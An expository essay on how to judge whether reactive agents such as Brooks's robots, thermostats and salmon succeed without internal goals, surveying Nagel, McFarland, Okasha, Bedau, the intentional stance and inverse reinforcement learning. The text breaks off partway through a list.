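# Judging Whether Reactive Agents Succeed When They Have No Internal Goals

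## What is a reactive agent, and in what sense are its goals implicit?

A reactive agent is a robot, animal or program that acts on what it senses now, with little or no memory and no plans. A floor-cleaning robot that turns whenever its bumper touches something is reactive, at least in how it turns. Biologists and engineers often say that such agents behave adaptively, meaning that their behaviour suits their circumstances, and sometimes that they behave almost as well as any agent could. Both claims need a standard of success. For a person, the natural standard is whatever the person was trying to do. A reactive agent may have nothing inside it that corresponds to trying, so the standard has to come from somewhere else. Philosophers of biology, animal behaviour researchers, roboticists and control engineers have all faced this problem, as have, more recently, people who attribute goals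 to AI systems.

The older picture of an intelligent machine was a cycle of sensing, thinking and acting. LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation* describes how roboticists who turned to reactive designs removed the thinking step, leaving a sense-act cycle. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes the basic unit of such a design, in which sensors feed a block of logic gates and the gates' output goes straight to the part that responds, such as a motor. The same input always produces the same output because the unit has no inner state that could change. Müller adds that the gates can still apply quite complex rules.

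An agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in every situation the agent can sense. π(a | s) is the probability of action a when the sensors read s. Müller's reflex unit always takes the same action for a given reading, so that action has probability 1 and every other action has probability 0.

An internal goal representation is a state inside the agent that stands for an outcome, helps to produce the agent's behaviour, and could change while everything else in the agent stayed the same. An engineer can test the last condition by altering only that state and seeing whether the agent now works towards a different outcome. Whether an agent has such a state cannot be determined from its policy, because an agent that plans each move and an agent that looks its moves up in a table can have exactly the same policy, although only the planner stores a goal. A goal is implicit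 when the agent's design tends to bring about some outcome and nothing inside the agent stands for that outcome.

### A planner, a light-follower and a thermostat

Shakey, a mobile robot that the research institute SRI ran in the late 1960s, is a clear case of a machine with a stored goal. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, recounts that Shakey and two similar robots each sensed their surroundings and built a two- or three-dimensional model of them. A planner then used only this model to find a course of action that would reach the goal the operators had set. A different goal would change what the robot did without any change to its sensors, model or planner. In some of the experiments, a person secretly moved a block while Shakey was running. The robot did not perceive the move, though it might later detect that the world had changed if the change affected its current subtask.

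A small vehicle of the sort the cyberneticist Valentino Braitenberg described has a light sensor on each side and a motor on each wheel. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. When a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. This wiring tends to bring the vehicle to the lamp, but no part of the vehicle represents that outcome. To make the vehicle turn away from lamps, an engineer has to uncross the wires, because there is no stored goal to edit.

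The thermostat is harder to place, and people who write about goals disagree over it. The biologist David McFarland's book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* offers terms for describing the disagreement. According to *Guilty Robots* (2009), a short notice of the book, a goal-achieving system can change its behaviour, for instance by stopping, once it has reached a certain goal. A goal-seeking system is designed to work towards a goal "without the goal being represented within the system". A goal-directed system contains a representation of the goal that informs its behaviour. *Goal attaining systems* (2011), a reader's notes on the same book, gives a buzzing doorbell as an example of a goal-achieving system, a marble that spins in a bowl and settles in the middle as an example of a goal-seeking one, and human planning and the thermostat as examples of goal-directed ones.

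The marble fits poorly with the wording in *Guilty Robots*, where a goal-seeking system is one that somebody designed to get somewhere, since nobody need have designed the marble and bowl. If they count anyway, then so does every physical system that settles into a resting state, and we can no longer use the term to distinguish the light-follower from a puddle. The definition seems to need design, or a substitute for it.

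*Goal attaining systems* ties a thermostat's goal-directedness to feedback control, in which the device compares the room with a set temperature and acts on the difference. Bennett denies that this amounts to having a goal. His thermostat, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, closes its switch whenever the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens it whenever the temperature rises to 70. This description of the switch explains everything the device does without mentioning a goal of keeping the room near 68. When a single physical account explains everything that an account in terms of goals does, Bennett holds that the physical account should be preferred and the other is false. For him, talk of goals becomes legitimate when a class of responses shares a single purpose but no single mechanism.

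Whether a thermostat represents its goal depends partly on its design. In Bennett's example, the number 68 appears nowhere in the device. A household thermostat, however, has a dial that affects its behaviour and can be turned without changing the rest of the mechanism. Müller reports a philosophical tradition that would count the dial as a representation of room temperature. On this view, a thing represents something because it has the function of doing so, and a maker can supply that function. He contrasts a thermometer with the "Weather Rock" outside an Australian club, a stone on a string with a sign explaining that when the rock is wet, it is raining. Both carry information, but people made the thermometer for that purpose. Müller also asks whether such a thing represents in its own right or only for its makers, and there is no agreed answer. An argument about agents without goals should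 therefore not depend on whether a thermostat represents its goal.

### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, turned reactive control into a research programme in the mid-1980s. Shakey's designers had divided the controller into stages, where perception produced a model, planning used the model to produce a plan, and the motors carried out the plan. Brooks divided it by what the robot could do. The slides (2021) on Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* list eight levels of competence. From lowest to highest, they are avoiding contact with objects, wandering without hitting things, exploring, building a map, noticing changes in the environment, reasoning about the world, forming plans, and revising them. Each level corresponds to a layer of control, and the engineer adds new layers to a robot that already works.

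Müller describes Allen, an early robot that had the bottom three layers. The avoiding layer kept the robot from hitting objects by treating each sonar echo as a force pushing it away. The wandering layer moved the robot around, and the exploring layer sent it to distant places. Each layer became active only when the layer below it was not busy. The layers were made of reflex units with timers, which passed signals along wires and shared no states. An engineer could change what the whole robot did without rewriting the existing layers by adding a unit that blocked another unit's output or overrode its input.

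Someone watching Allen would probably say that it was trying to explore the building without bumping into anything. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks held that the robot had no central representation or central control, only competing behaviours, and that the observer read a central purpose into it. Jordanous (2020), in a historical study of the same title, treats that paper as seminal. In 1990, in a passage that Müller quotes, Brooks had written that in his robots "seemingly goal-directed behavior emerges from the interactions of simpler non goal-directed behaviors."

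Maja Mataric built a simpler example, a wall-following robot that Maes describes in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*. One of its modules steers the robot towards the wall when the distance to the wall is above a threshold, and another steers it away when the distance is below a threshold. Neither is a wall-following module, but when both run together, the robot follows walls reliably.

Müller doubts that "emergent" is the right word for this behavior. Allen avoids obstacles because its makers designed the control system to make it do so, and they kept adjusting their machines until the machines behaved as desired. He allows that some states in such a robot could count as representing goals, since the designer set them with a result in mind. He is right about the word and right that there is a purpose behind the robot, but that purpose is the designer's. A state that a designer chose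 with an outcome in mind need not represent that outcome. For example, the strength of the push that Allen's controller assigns to an echo affects how far the robot stays from a chair, but it does not represent the robot having crossed the room undamaged.

Brooks's titles encouraged people to think that he had rejected representation altogether. What he wrote was narrower. Even in *Intelligence without Representation* the claim was that a robot needs no *explicit* representation of the world or of its own intentions in order to behave intelligently. Müller also quotes two passages from the later parts of *Intelligence Without Reason*. In one, Brooks grants that there can be representations which are partial models of the world. In the other, he restates the thesis of the earlier paper as a claim about "explicit manipulable internal representations". His robot Toto built up a graph of places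 as it wandered, and Brooks was content to say that it had a map and a sense of where it was on the map. Müller concludes that the lasting part of the proposal is the refusal of a central controller, with the refusal of representation much less important. For judging success, the useful lesson is that a model of the world and a goal are separate things to have. A map like Toto's records where places are, and a robot could store one without storing any place as the place to be. (How far creatures of this kind can get is another matter; Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, replied to Brooks that creatures without concepts can cope with fairly sophisticated environments, but only up to a limit.)

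Brooks credits Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling with one of the ideas behind the new robotics, that an observer can legitimately talk about an agent's beliefs and goals even if the agent manipulates no symbols while it runs. A designer can reason about goals in full detail and then compile the results into a circuit that does none of that reasoning when it runs. More recently, Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, have placed goals in the interaction between body and surroundings. They treat a goal as a transient attractor, a state towards which the whole loop of sensing and moving tends for a while. An attractor exists whether or not anyone is watching, so calling a goal implicit should not suggest that it is imaginary. Allen's tendency to avoid the furniture is a fact about Allen, but the observer chooses which of Allen's tendencies to call a goal.

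### The forms an agent's goals can take

Maes defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment. She defines goals broadly, to include end states the agent tries to achieve, rewards it tries to maximise, and internal needs it has to keep within a "viability zone", the range in which it goes on functioning. Later in the paper she accepts that a goal may be an emergent, observable property that results from several internal structures interacting with the environment and doesn't belong to any one of them.

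These forms call for different kinds of scoring. An end state gives a yes or no, perhaps with a time attached. A reward gives a running total, so one agent can do somewhat better than another without either having failed. A viability zone is scored by whether the agent ever crosses its boundary. All three kinds of scoring can be applied whether or not anything inside the agent represents the state, the reward or the boundary. Shakey stored its end state, while the light-follower stores nothing and has an end state in the sense that it ends up at the lamp.

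Maes also uses "adaptive" more strictly than biologists usually do. She calls an agent adaptive only if it gets better at achieving its goals with experience. A fixed reflex that suits its surroundings perfectly would be adaptive in the biologist's sense but not in hers, because it never improves.

### A cleaning robot with no goals

Take a cleaning robot simple enough to describe completely. A full battery holds 20 units of charge. Every step costs one unit. The room is small, so the robot is never more than 6 steps from its charger, and a visit to the charger fills the battery again. The robot has a gauge that reads its charge and a sensor that picks up the direction of the charger. Its policy has two lines:

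- If the charge is above T, move about with the brushes running.
- If the charge is T or less, head for the charger.

T is a fixed number that the engineer chose. The robot must reach the charger with at least 1 unit left, or it stops where it is.

Nothing in this robot represents the goal "stay charged" or "clean the floor". T marks the charge level at which one behaviour gives way to another, much like the thresholds in Mataric's robot. It influences the behaviour, and an engineer could change it while leaving everything else alone, but it does not represent an outcome. A thermostat works to hold a room near its setting, whereas the robot does not work to hold its charge at T. Its charge falls below T on the way to the charger and is well above T when it leaves. Cleaning is even further from being a stored goal, since the brushes turn whether or not the floor is dirty.

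In McFarland's terms, the robot is goal-seeking with respect to its charge, because somebody designed it to tend to stay charged and the design contains no representation of that result. In Maes's terms, it has a need with a viability zone, whose lower edge is 1 unit of charge on arrival. That edge appears only in the description of the robot. The robot "must reach the charger" only because its battery runs down and somebody wants it to keep running.

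### The puzzle

Success ordinarily means getting what one is aiming at. The cleaning robot aims at nothing, so it seems that it can neither succeed nor fail, and some people have accepted something close to that. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay about a robot that fires a laser at whatever it detects as blue, argues that the trouble began with the robot's name, because the robot "is not maximizing or minimizing anything." McFarland came close to this view about animals. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, he questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour, while the philosopher Alan Montefiore argued that nobody could make sense of human language without it.

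Yet an owner who finds the cleaning robot dead in the middle of the floor will say that it failed, and the owner is probably not just confused. Maes, a roboticist, calls an agent effective if it eventually achieves its goals. That definition works for Shakey, whose goals an operator typed in, but it doesn't help when the goals are emergent properties that an observer picks out. The cleaning robot also tends to wear out the carpet and increase the electricity bill, and nobody calls it effective for doing so, so the observer needs a reason for counting some emergent properties as goals and not others.

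The puzzle becomes easier to handle if we separate three questions, the first of which is what standard to judge the agent by. McFarland's thought experiment about a robotic sheepdog, in an extract on OUPblog, shows that people can disagree about the standard while agreeing on everything the robot does. The robot's overriding priority is to keep the flock together, and it is an automaton that "can do no other". When a sheep goes lame, the robot slows the whole flock to that sheep's pace, while the person working with it would prefer to leave the sheep behind. The robot is doing well by the priority its designer built in, but badly by the wishes of the person working with it. We cannot tell which standard to use by inspecting the robot's behaviour. McFarland remarks that we can at least ask the designer of a robot, which we cannot do with an animal.

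Once someone has fixed the standard, whether the agent meets it is a question of fact. If the standard is that the cleaning robot always reaches its charger with at least 1 unit left, whether it does depends on T and the size of the room. If the robot were moved to a warehouse with its policy unchanged, it might run out of power on the first day. Maes draws the general lesson that anyone who wants to prove something about how such an agent will perform has to model the environment as well as the agent.

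An agent can meet a standard for reasons that have little to do with how it works. A robot with no rule about charge may, in a cupboard, bump into its charger so often that it never runs down. It meets the same standard as the robot with the threshold, but it does so because the cupboard is small, and almost any policy would have done as well there. Herbert Simon made a related point about an ant on a beach, whose winding path, as Maes retells it, comes more from the complexity of the beach than from any in the ant. To decide whether a policy deserves credit, one has to ask what would have happened under a different policy in the same place, or under the same policy in a harder environment.

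## Is reaching the same end state despite disturbances enough for success?

The oldest way to find a standard for an agent with no stored goal is to watch where it ends up. If it reaches the same state from many starting points, and returns there after being disturbed, then perhaps that state is its goal and reaching it is success. Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a reprint of a 1945 chapter, found end-directed activity of this kind in the development, physiology and behaviour of organisms. A goal in this sense is an outcome, not a thought about an outcome. Butterfill (2021), in *Goals and Targets*, uses the word the same way when he imagines swinging a child around, which makes her laugh and also breaks a vase. The same movement produced both outcomes, but only the laugh was its goal.

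### Feedback and directive correlation

Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow gave the proposal an engineering form in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). According to Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), they closely associated purposive behaviour with negative feedback, in which a system responds to its distance from some state by acting to reduce that distance.

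A small calculation shows what feedback does and doesn't guarantee. Suppose that the system is a distance e from the state, and that at each step it moves back by k times that distance. The next distance is then

e′ = e − ke = (1 − k)e.

With k = 0.5, the distance halves at every step. With k = 1.5, the system overshoots, but each overshoot is half the size of the last, so it still settles. With k = 2, it swings from side to side forever, and with any larger k the swings grow. Rosenblueth and his co-authors knew of machines that constantly correct themselves but overshoot every time and never settle at the target, and they called this undamped feedback.

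Feedback does not require a stored target. The light-following vehicle has none, yet turning towards the lamp reduces the difference in light reaching its two sensors.

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offered a more general idea, directive correlation, which also covers actions too quick to correct midway. When a chicken pecks at a grain, the grain's position determines which peck would succeed and, through the chicken's eyes, which peck the chicken makes. Let r(c) be the peck the chicken makes when the grain is at position c. The peck and the grain are directively correlated, with respect to eating, if, for every position c in some range, r(c) would get a grain at c but miss a grain at any other position. One successful peck can't establish this, because the definition concerns what the chicken would do if the grain were somewhere else.

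### Nagel's three conditions

The version that later writers discuss most is the philosopher Ernest Nagel's, published in 1961 and revised in 1977. His standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes a mechanism with two components, the kidneys, which take water out of the blood, and the muscles, which release water into it. When someone drinks a large glass of water, the proportion rises, so the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less until it falls again. When the person sweats, the kidneys remove less and the muscles release more.

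Nagel's first two conditions describe this pattern. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach the outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if, within limits, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Tugby sets out the formal version in his book *Teleology* (2024). Suppose a system S is in state G, and one of its parts changes in a way that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. S is "directively organized" towards G if the other parts then change so that S stays in G or heads back to it. The more such changes S can compensate for, the more directively organized it is.

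Nagel's third condition, orthogonality, requires the variables that govern the system to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. The condition is meant to exclude responses that follow from physical law alone. A chicken that pecks at grain isn't excluded, because the laws of nature would also allow a chicken that always pecks to the left of the grain.

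### A marble in a bowl

A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the side, and rolls back when someone nudges it. It is plastic and persistent with respect to lying at the bottom, so only Nagel's orthogonality condition could exclude it from the class of goal-directed systems. Gravity and the shape of the bowl fix one restoring force for each position of the marble, but that dependence can't be what disqualifies it, because a healthy body's restoring response also depends on the disturbance, which is why its blood stays near 90 per cent water. Nagel therefore has to specify which variables must be independent of which. Bedau considers six ways of doing this and rejects them all.

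| Proposed condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band, whose length varies with the temperature, passes |
| At least two independent forces restore the state | A steel pendulum hanging above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The blood system fails, because kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |
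| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent of each other | The blood system fails, because a working regulator matches one to the other |
| They are independent apart from the matching that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, because the matching depends on the bowl being intact |
| The causal link between them is not simple and direct | A pendulum passes if its string changes length with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

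The fifth condition was Nagel's own reply to a critic. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose arms spread as the engine speeds up. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the match between them comes from how the machine is assembled, not from the laws of nature. Bedau answers that the same is true of a marble in a bowl if someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides. A defender of the condition might object that shattering the bowl destroys one of the things we measure, whereas disconnecting the governor leaves both variables in place. That objection holds for the shattered bowl but not for the sliced one, since a marble on the flat base still has a position and nothing pushes it back. Bedau seems right that structure matters for both the governor and the bowl.

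Tugby suggests in *Teleology* that the defender could accept that the marble is directively organized, if such organization comes in degrees and the marble has a little of it while a homing missile has a lot. Nagel resisted this because nearly everything that settles into equilibrium would then count, a concern familiar from McFarland's goal-seeking systems. Tugby's suggestion survives this objection, since a scale still distinguishes high degrees from low ones. But it doesn't help us judge success, because the scale measures how many disturbances a system can absorb, and a system can absorb many on its way to a state that nobody has reason to want.

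Barandiaran and Rama start from the same idea, treating goals as transient attractors, but they also require a system to start an action, adjust it along the way, and end it by coherently registering success, persisting or giving up. The marble fails these requirements because it never starts or gives up anything.

### A salmon whose stream has dried up

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) considers a salmon returning from the sea to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. The fish still seems to be heading home, but it will not get there from any starting position or by any route, so it fails plasticity if plasticity requires actually reaching the outcome. Okasha thinks the case also defeats any definition based on feedback alone.

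The natural defence appeals to what would have happened. If the stream had been flowing, the salmon would have swum up it. Tugby examines this defence using the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. We want to say that the cat is after a mouse because it would have chased one that appeared. But it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, even though it wasn't crouching there for cream. And if its owner had offered it something tastier just as a mouse came out, the cat would not have caught the mouse, although it had been waiting for one.

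A defender can exclude such interference by adding "unless there is an obstacle". Tugby objects that nobody could list every possible obstacle, and that if an obstacle is just whatever stops the outcome, the claim becomes the trivial one that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. He doesn't claim to have refuted every account of this kind, but he recommends taking seriously the alternative that goal-directedness is a real property of certain complex systems, perhaps a kind of power, which explains what they would do and can't be reduced to it.

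For practical purposes, a weaker condition may be enough for the defender. Tugby mentions David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's general account of dispositions, on which a thing has a disposition if it would show the relevant response in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A biologist could apply this to salmon by counting how many reach home in years when the streams are flowing. The dry year would then be one bad case among many. The biologist would have to choose the cases and decide what proportion is enough, but that is an ordinary part of designing a test. Tugby's exotic interruptions would hardly affect the count.

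Counting how often an agent reaches an end state doesn't help identify its goal if the agent fails every time. Tugby borrows an example from another critic, Ehring, of a bird of prey that systematically misses its mark and so wounds its prey instead of killing it. If we infer the bird's goal from what it does, and from what it would do in other circumstances, we conclude that its goal is to wound and count its consistent failures as successes.

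### Several regular end points

In a room with two lamps, the light-following vehicle usually ends up at one or the other, depending on where it starts, so it doesn't reach the same end state from everywhere. A defender can say that its goal is to reach either lamp, or that it has a different goal in each part of the room. Its movements don't favour one description over the other.

More often, several outcomes occur together. The cleaning robot regularly recharges its battery and wears out the carpet. Here the persistence condition is more useful than it was with the marble, because an experimenter can disturb one outcome at a time. If someone carries the robot to the far corner when its charge is low, it compensates by driving back to the charger, but if someone lays a tougher carpet, it does nothing to restore the usual rate of wear.

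Okasha recounts a biological example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Wright held that the goal of the movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can establish with artificial lights, even though the movement's function, the benefit for which natural selection favoured it, is something that normally goes along with the light. (Wright thought it was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators.)

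Experiments like these reduce the number of candidates, but the one that remains may be an odd standard for success. Suppose somebody unplugs the cleaning robot's charger without disabling the signal that the robot steers by. When the robot's battery falls to T, it drives to the dead charger and keeps heading for it until it has no power left. Being at the charger is therefore the state it pursues most robustly, and by that standard it has succeeded, although its owner wanted a charged battery. Nagel required the goal state to be distinctive of the system, which would exclude some of the by-products, but being at the charger is quite distinctive of this robot.

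### Mayr's program and Okasha's alternatives

In Okasha's summary, the biologist Ernst Mayr located the goal inside the organism, in an evolved program that guides some processes to the end point at which they stop. The program encodes the goal in its instructions for the process. Because it exists before the process begins, nothing in the future has to cause anything in the present. Programs may be closed, with fixed instructions, or open to what the animal learns. Mayr agreed that negative feedback often helps a process reach its end, but he thought it only improves precision.

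This view accounts well for the salmon, because the fish has the program whether or not the stream has water. It excludes the marble, which has no program. If a process has several regular end points, the goal is the one the program encodes.

Suppes (2012) reviews Nagel's objections in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. For instance, a program controls the knee-jerk reflex, but the reflex isn't persistent and we wouldn't call it goal-directed. According to Okasha, Nagel also objected that nobody can see the program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha rightly finds this unconvincing, since how we recognise a thing and what makes it that thing are separate questions. His own objection is that the genome doesn't work like a fixed list of instructions, because which genes are active often depends on the environment. He regards the program as a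 metaphor at best.

The cleaning robot's policy is literally a program, and it keeps the robot charged without representing that outcome. So Mayr needs an extra argument to get from "the program contains the instructions" to "the program contains the goal."

Okasha concludes that behaviour heavily underdetermines the goal, and that two accounts of goal-directedness remain. One is that goal-directed processes share an inner state that represents the end point and helps bring it about. The representation needn't be conscious, and some animals act to reduce the difference between the represented state and the actual one. The other is that observers project goals onto processes that remind them of deliberate action. Okasha takes projection seriously because the supposedly goal-directed processes include a tadpole becoming a frog, a salamander regrowing a limb and a salmon finding its stream,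 and understanding how one works doesn't help us understand the others. Psychologists have also found that, from an early age, people see purposes where there are none. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take a similar view of artificial agents, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Okasha says that Nagel took for granted that the distinction between goal-directed and other behavior is objective. But Nagel is more cautious in a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes. He notes that people once thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, and he calls it an open question whether the current distinction always has an objective basis.

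If Okasha's two options are the only ones, every goal we attribute to a reactive agent is a projection, since reactive agents by definition lack the inner representation. Bedau objects to making goals depend on human interest. If they did, no system would have been goal-directed before people existed, forms of life that nobody ever discovers would have no goals, and a person could give a marble a goal by caring about it. These objections count against the claim that our interest creates a goal, but not against the weaker claim that it selects one of the things a system already tends to do.

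### Implicit goals as causal convergence

The philosopher Michael Trestman developed a version of that third possibility in 2012. He distinguishes explicit goal-directedness, which involves representing a goal state, from implicit goal-directedness, which depends only on causes. A system has an implicit goal when its behaviour shows "coherent dynamical convergence" on a result, meaning that the behaviour makes the result come about under a range of disturbances and starting conditions. This convergence has to come from a specific causal structure, so it isn't enough that the result often happens. He thinks that implicit goals, explicit goals and evolutionary functions usually coincide in animals, but that any of them can occur without the others.

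The marble reaches the same end state despite disturbances as well as anything does. Orthogonality requires a possible contrast case in which the system responds differently to the same stimulus. Trestman accepts that this requirement helps with trivial cases like a pendulum, but denies that it deals with every difficult case. Anyone who uses it to exclude the marble still has to answer Bedau and say exactly which contrasts count.

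His account does better with the salmon. The fish's way of steering would bring it home from many places if the stream were flowing, and this causal fact doesn't require the fish to have a picture of the stream in its head. He suspects that a goal would need an explicit representation if the laws of nature made it impossible, but no law of nature prevents the dry stream from flowing. The defender still has to specify the conditions under which the fish would get home, which was Tugby's difficulty.

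Under the definition, the cleaning robot's implicit goals include being at the charger and, usually, having a full battery, since under normal conditions being at the charger leads to a full battery. An agent can therefore have several implicit goals, which seems acceptable and limits what Okasha's argument establishes. Underdetermination is a serious problem for anyone trying to identify a single goal for a reactive agent, but much less of a problem for finding out which outcomes the agent's behaviour makes robust, because an agent can make several outcomes robust at once and experimenters can test for each.

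### From an end state to success

A thermostat with a faulty sensor may hold a house at a steady 50 degrees Fahrenheit while the people inside shiver. If its goal is the state it keeps returning to, it is working perfectly. Bedau makes the general point that this view would assign the wrong goal to a malfunctioning system. A theorist of implicit goals can accept that result, since the thermostat does converge on 50 degrees, but it is a problem for anyone judging success. A standard for success has to allow for an agent that does badly every time, which is impossible if the standard is the end state the agent itself keeps reaching.

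Bedau argues that an ordinary marble settling in a bowl has no goal because its settling has no value for anyone. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and a person who uses a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. These marbles roll exactly as an ordinary one would, but now it makes sense to ask whether the system is working, because the settling benefits the creature or the person. Adding complexity doesn't have this effect, since an elaborate solar system can contain simple equilibrium systems and still have no goals.

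On Bedau's account, something is good for a creature if it promotes the creature's own interests, which don't depend on what anyone else thinks of the creature. Water is good for a plant. A steady flow of water keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. The cleaning robot is presumably more like the whirlpool than the plant, so if staying charged is good, it is good for the robot's owner.

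The view that a goal must benefit someone is open to doubt as a theory of goal-directedness, since people sometimes pursue aims that benefit nobody, themselves included. It is more plausible as a view about success. Evidence that an agent reliably reaches a state helps us predict what it will do next. To conclude that the agent has done well, we also have to assume that the state is good for someone or is what somebody wanted. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon could turn out, contrary to its designer's intentions, to be organised to kill innocent people. It might pursue them around every obstacle, and an observer could not tell from its movements that anything had gone wrong.

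## Can a goal be recovered by asking what the behaviour optimises?

An observer can try to infer an agent's goal by asking which goal its choices would serve best. Unlike looking at where the agent ends up, this method allows for failure. If a hawk dives well but a gust of wind carries its prey out of reach, catching prey is still the goal that best explains the dive. The method also suits reactive agents because it doesn't require looking inside them.

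The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of explanation the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it would believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Someone who takes the physical stance instead predicts the behaviour from the system's make-up and the laws of physics. In his view, we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

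In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare the two stances on a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing program. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The program is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level by picking each move from the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and helps an opponent predict its play. So an agent can be entirely reactive and still be an excellent candidate for the intentional stance. But the stance can supply a standard of success only if the behaviour fits one goal, or at least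 a few, better than all the others.

### A goal for every deterministic policy

McGregor, timorl and Virgo give a mathematical version of the stance in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025) and the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They describe an agent only by its policy π, which may use the whole history of readings and actions, so reactive policies are a special case. The observer then attributes to the agent an environment ε, which receives the agent's actions and returns sensor readings. On every step, ε also produces either a success signal, which the agent never senses, or nothing.

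Let S(π, ε) be the probability that at least one success ever occurs when policy π runs in environment ε. A policy is optimal for ε if no other policy has a higher S. If π is optimal for ε, the observer can consistently describe the agent as believing it is in ε and trying to bring about whatever the success signal marks. The attributed environment therefore represents both what the agent supposedly believes and what it supposedly wants.

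McGregor and his co-authors prove that a policy is the *only* optimal policy for some environment if and only if it is deterministic. To prove that every deterministic policy π qualifies, they build an environment that sends random sensor readings, all equally likely. As long as the agent keeps doing what π would do, each step brings a success with probability 3/4. Once the agent departs from π, no later step can bring a success.

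The probability that an agent following π forever has had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so S(π, ε) = 1. An agent that departs from π on step n gets only n chances and fails with probability (1/4)ⁿ, which is 1 in 64 if it departs on the third step. The risk is smaller if the agent departs later or only after an unusual run of readings. But every run of readings can occur, so the risk is never zero, and only π succeeds with certainty.

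Random policies fail to be uniquely optimal because each is a mixture of other policies. If π consists of following π′ with probability α and π″ otherwise, then

S(π, ε) = αS(π′, ε) + (1 − α)S(π″, ε).

An average can't exceed both of the numbers in it, so at least one of the two component policies does as well as π. (A random policy can still tie for best. In an environment where success never occurs, every policy does.)

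Suppose the engineer who built the cleaning robot mistypes the threshold T as 2, so that the robot turns for home with two units of charge left and usually runs out of charge on the way. If the robot moves without making random choices, there is an environment for which this policy, and no other, is optimal. That environment need not resemble the living room the robot actually cleans, and McGregor and colleagues leave the agent's true surroundings out of their framework. An observer who may choose the beliefs as well as the goal can therefore interpret any mistake as a correct response to some imagined situation.

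McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to tell agents from other systems by some special feature of their behaviour. But they don't think all these attributions are equally good. They suspect it would rarely if ever be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must do exactly what it does or fail. They list as a limitation that their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another, and suggest that limits on what an agent can compute or remember may provide a way to do so.

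Such limits change the theorem. In McGregor and colleagues' version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a motorway has endless identical exits, and a driver with no memory wants to take the second. A driver who always continues never gets off, and one who always turns takes the first exit. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2. The uniquely best policy for drivers without memory is therefore a random one. A driver who could count would do better, so whether a policy is optimal depends on which other policies we compare it with.

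### When the environment is known

The theorem allows an invented environment, but Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) treats the environment as given. The observer knows how the world responds to each action and wants to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world. An optimal policy yields the largest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

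If the reward is the same in every state, all policies collect the same total, so all of them are optimal. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour whatever. Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy π is optimal. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. A reward belongs to the set when

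Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

Constant rewards always satisfy this condition because they make both sides equal. To choose among the other rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those that made the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, and those that were small or zero in most states. These preferences are sensible, but the researcher chooses them rather than inferring them from the behaviour.

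The problem gets worse if the agent may make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), split the explanation of a policy into a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all of the agent's biases and blunders. Very different pairs produce the same policy:

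- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does;
- a planner that ignores rewards and produces the agent's behaviour regardless, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always does the worst thing possible, with a penalty for doing exactly what the agent does.

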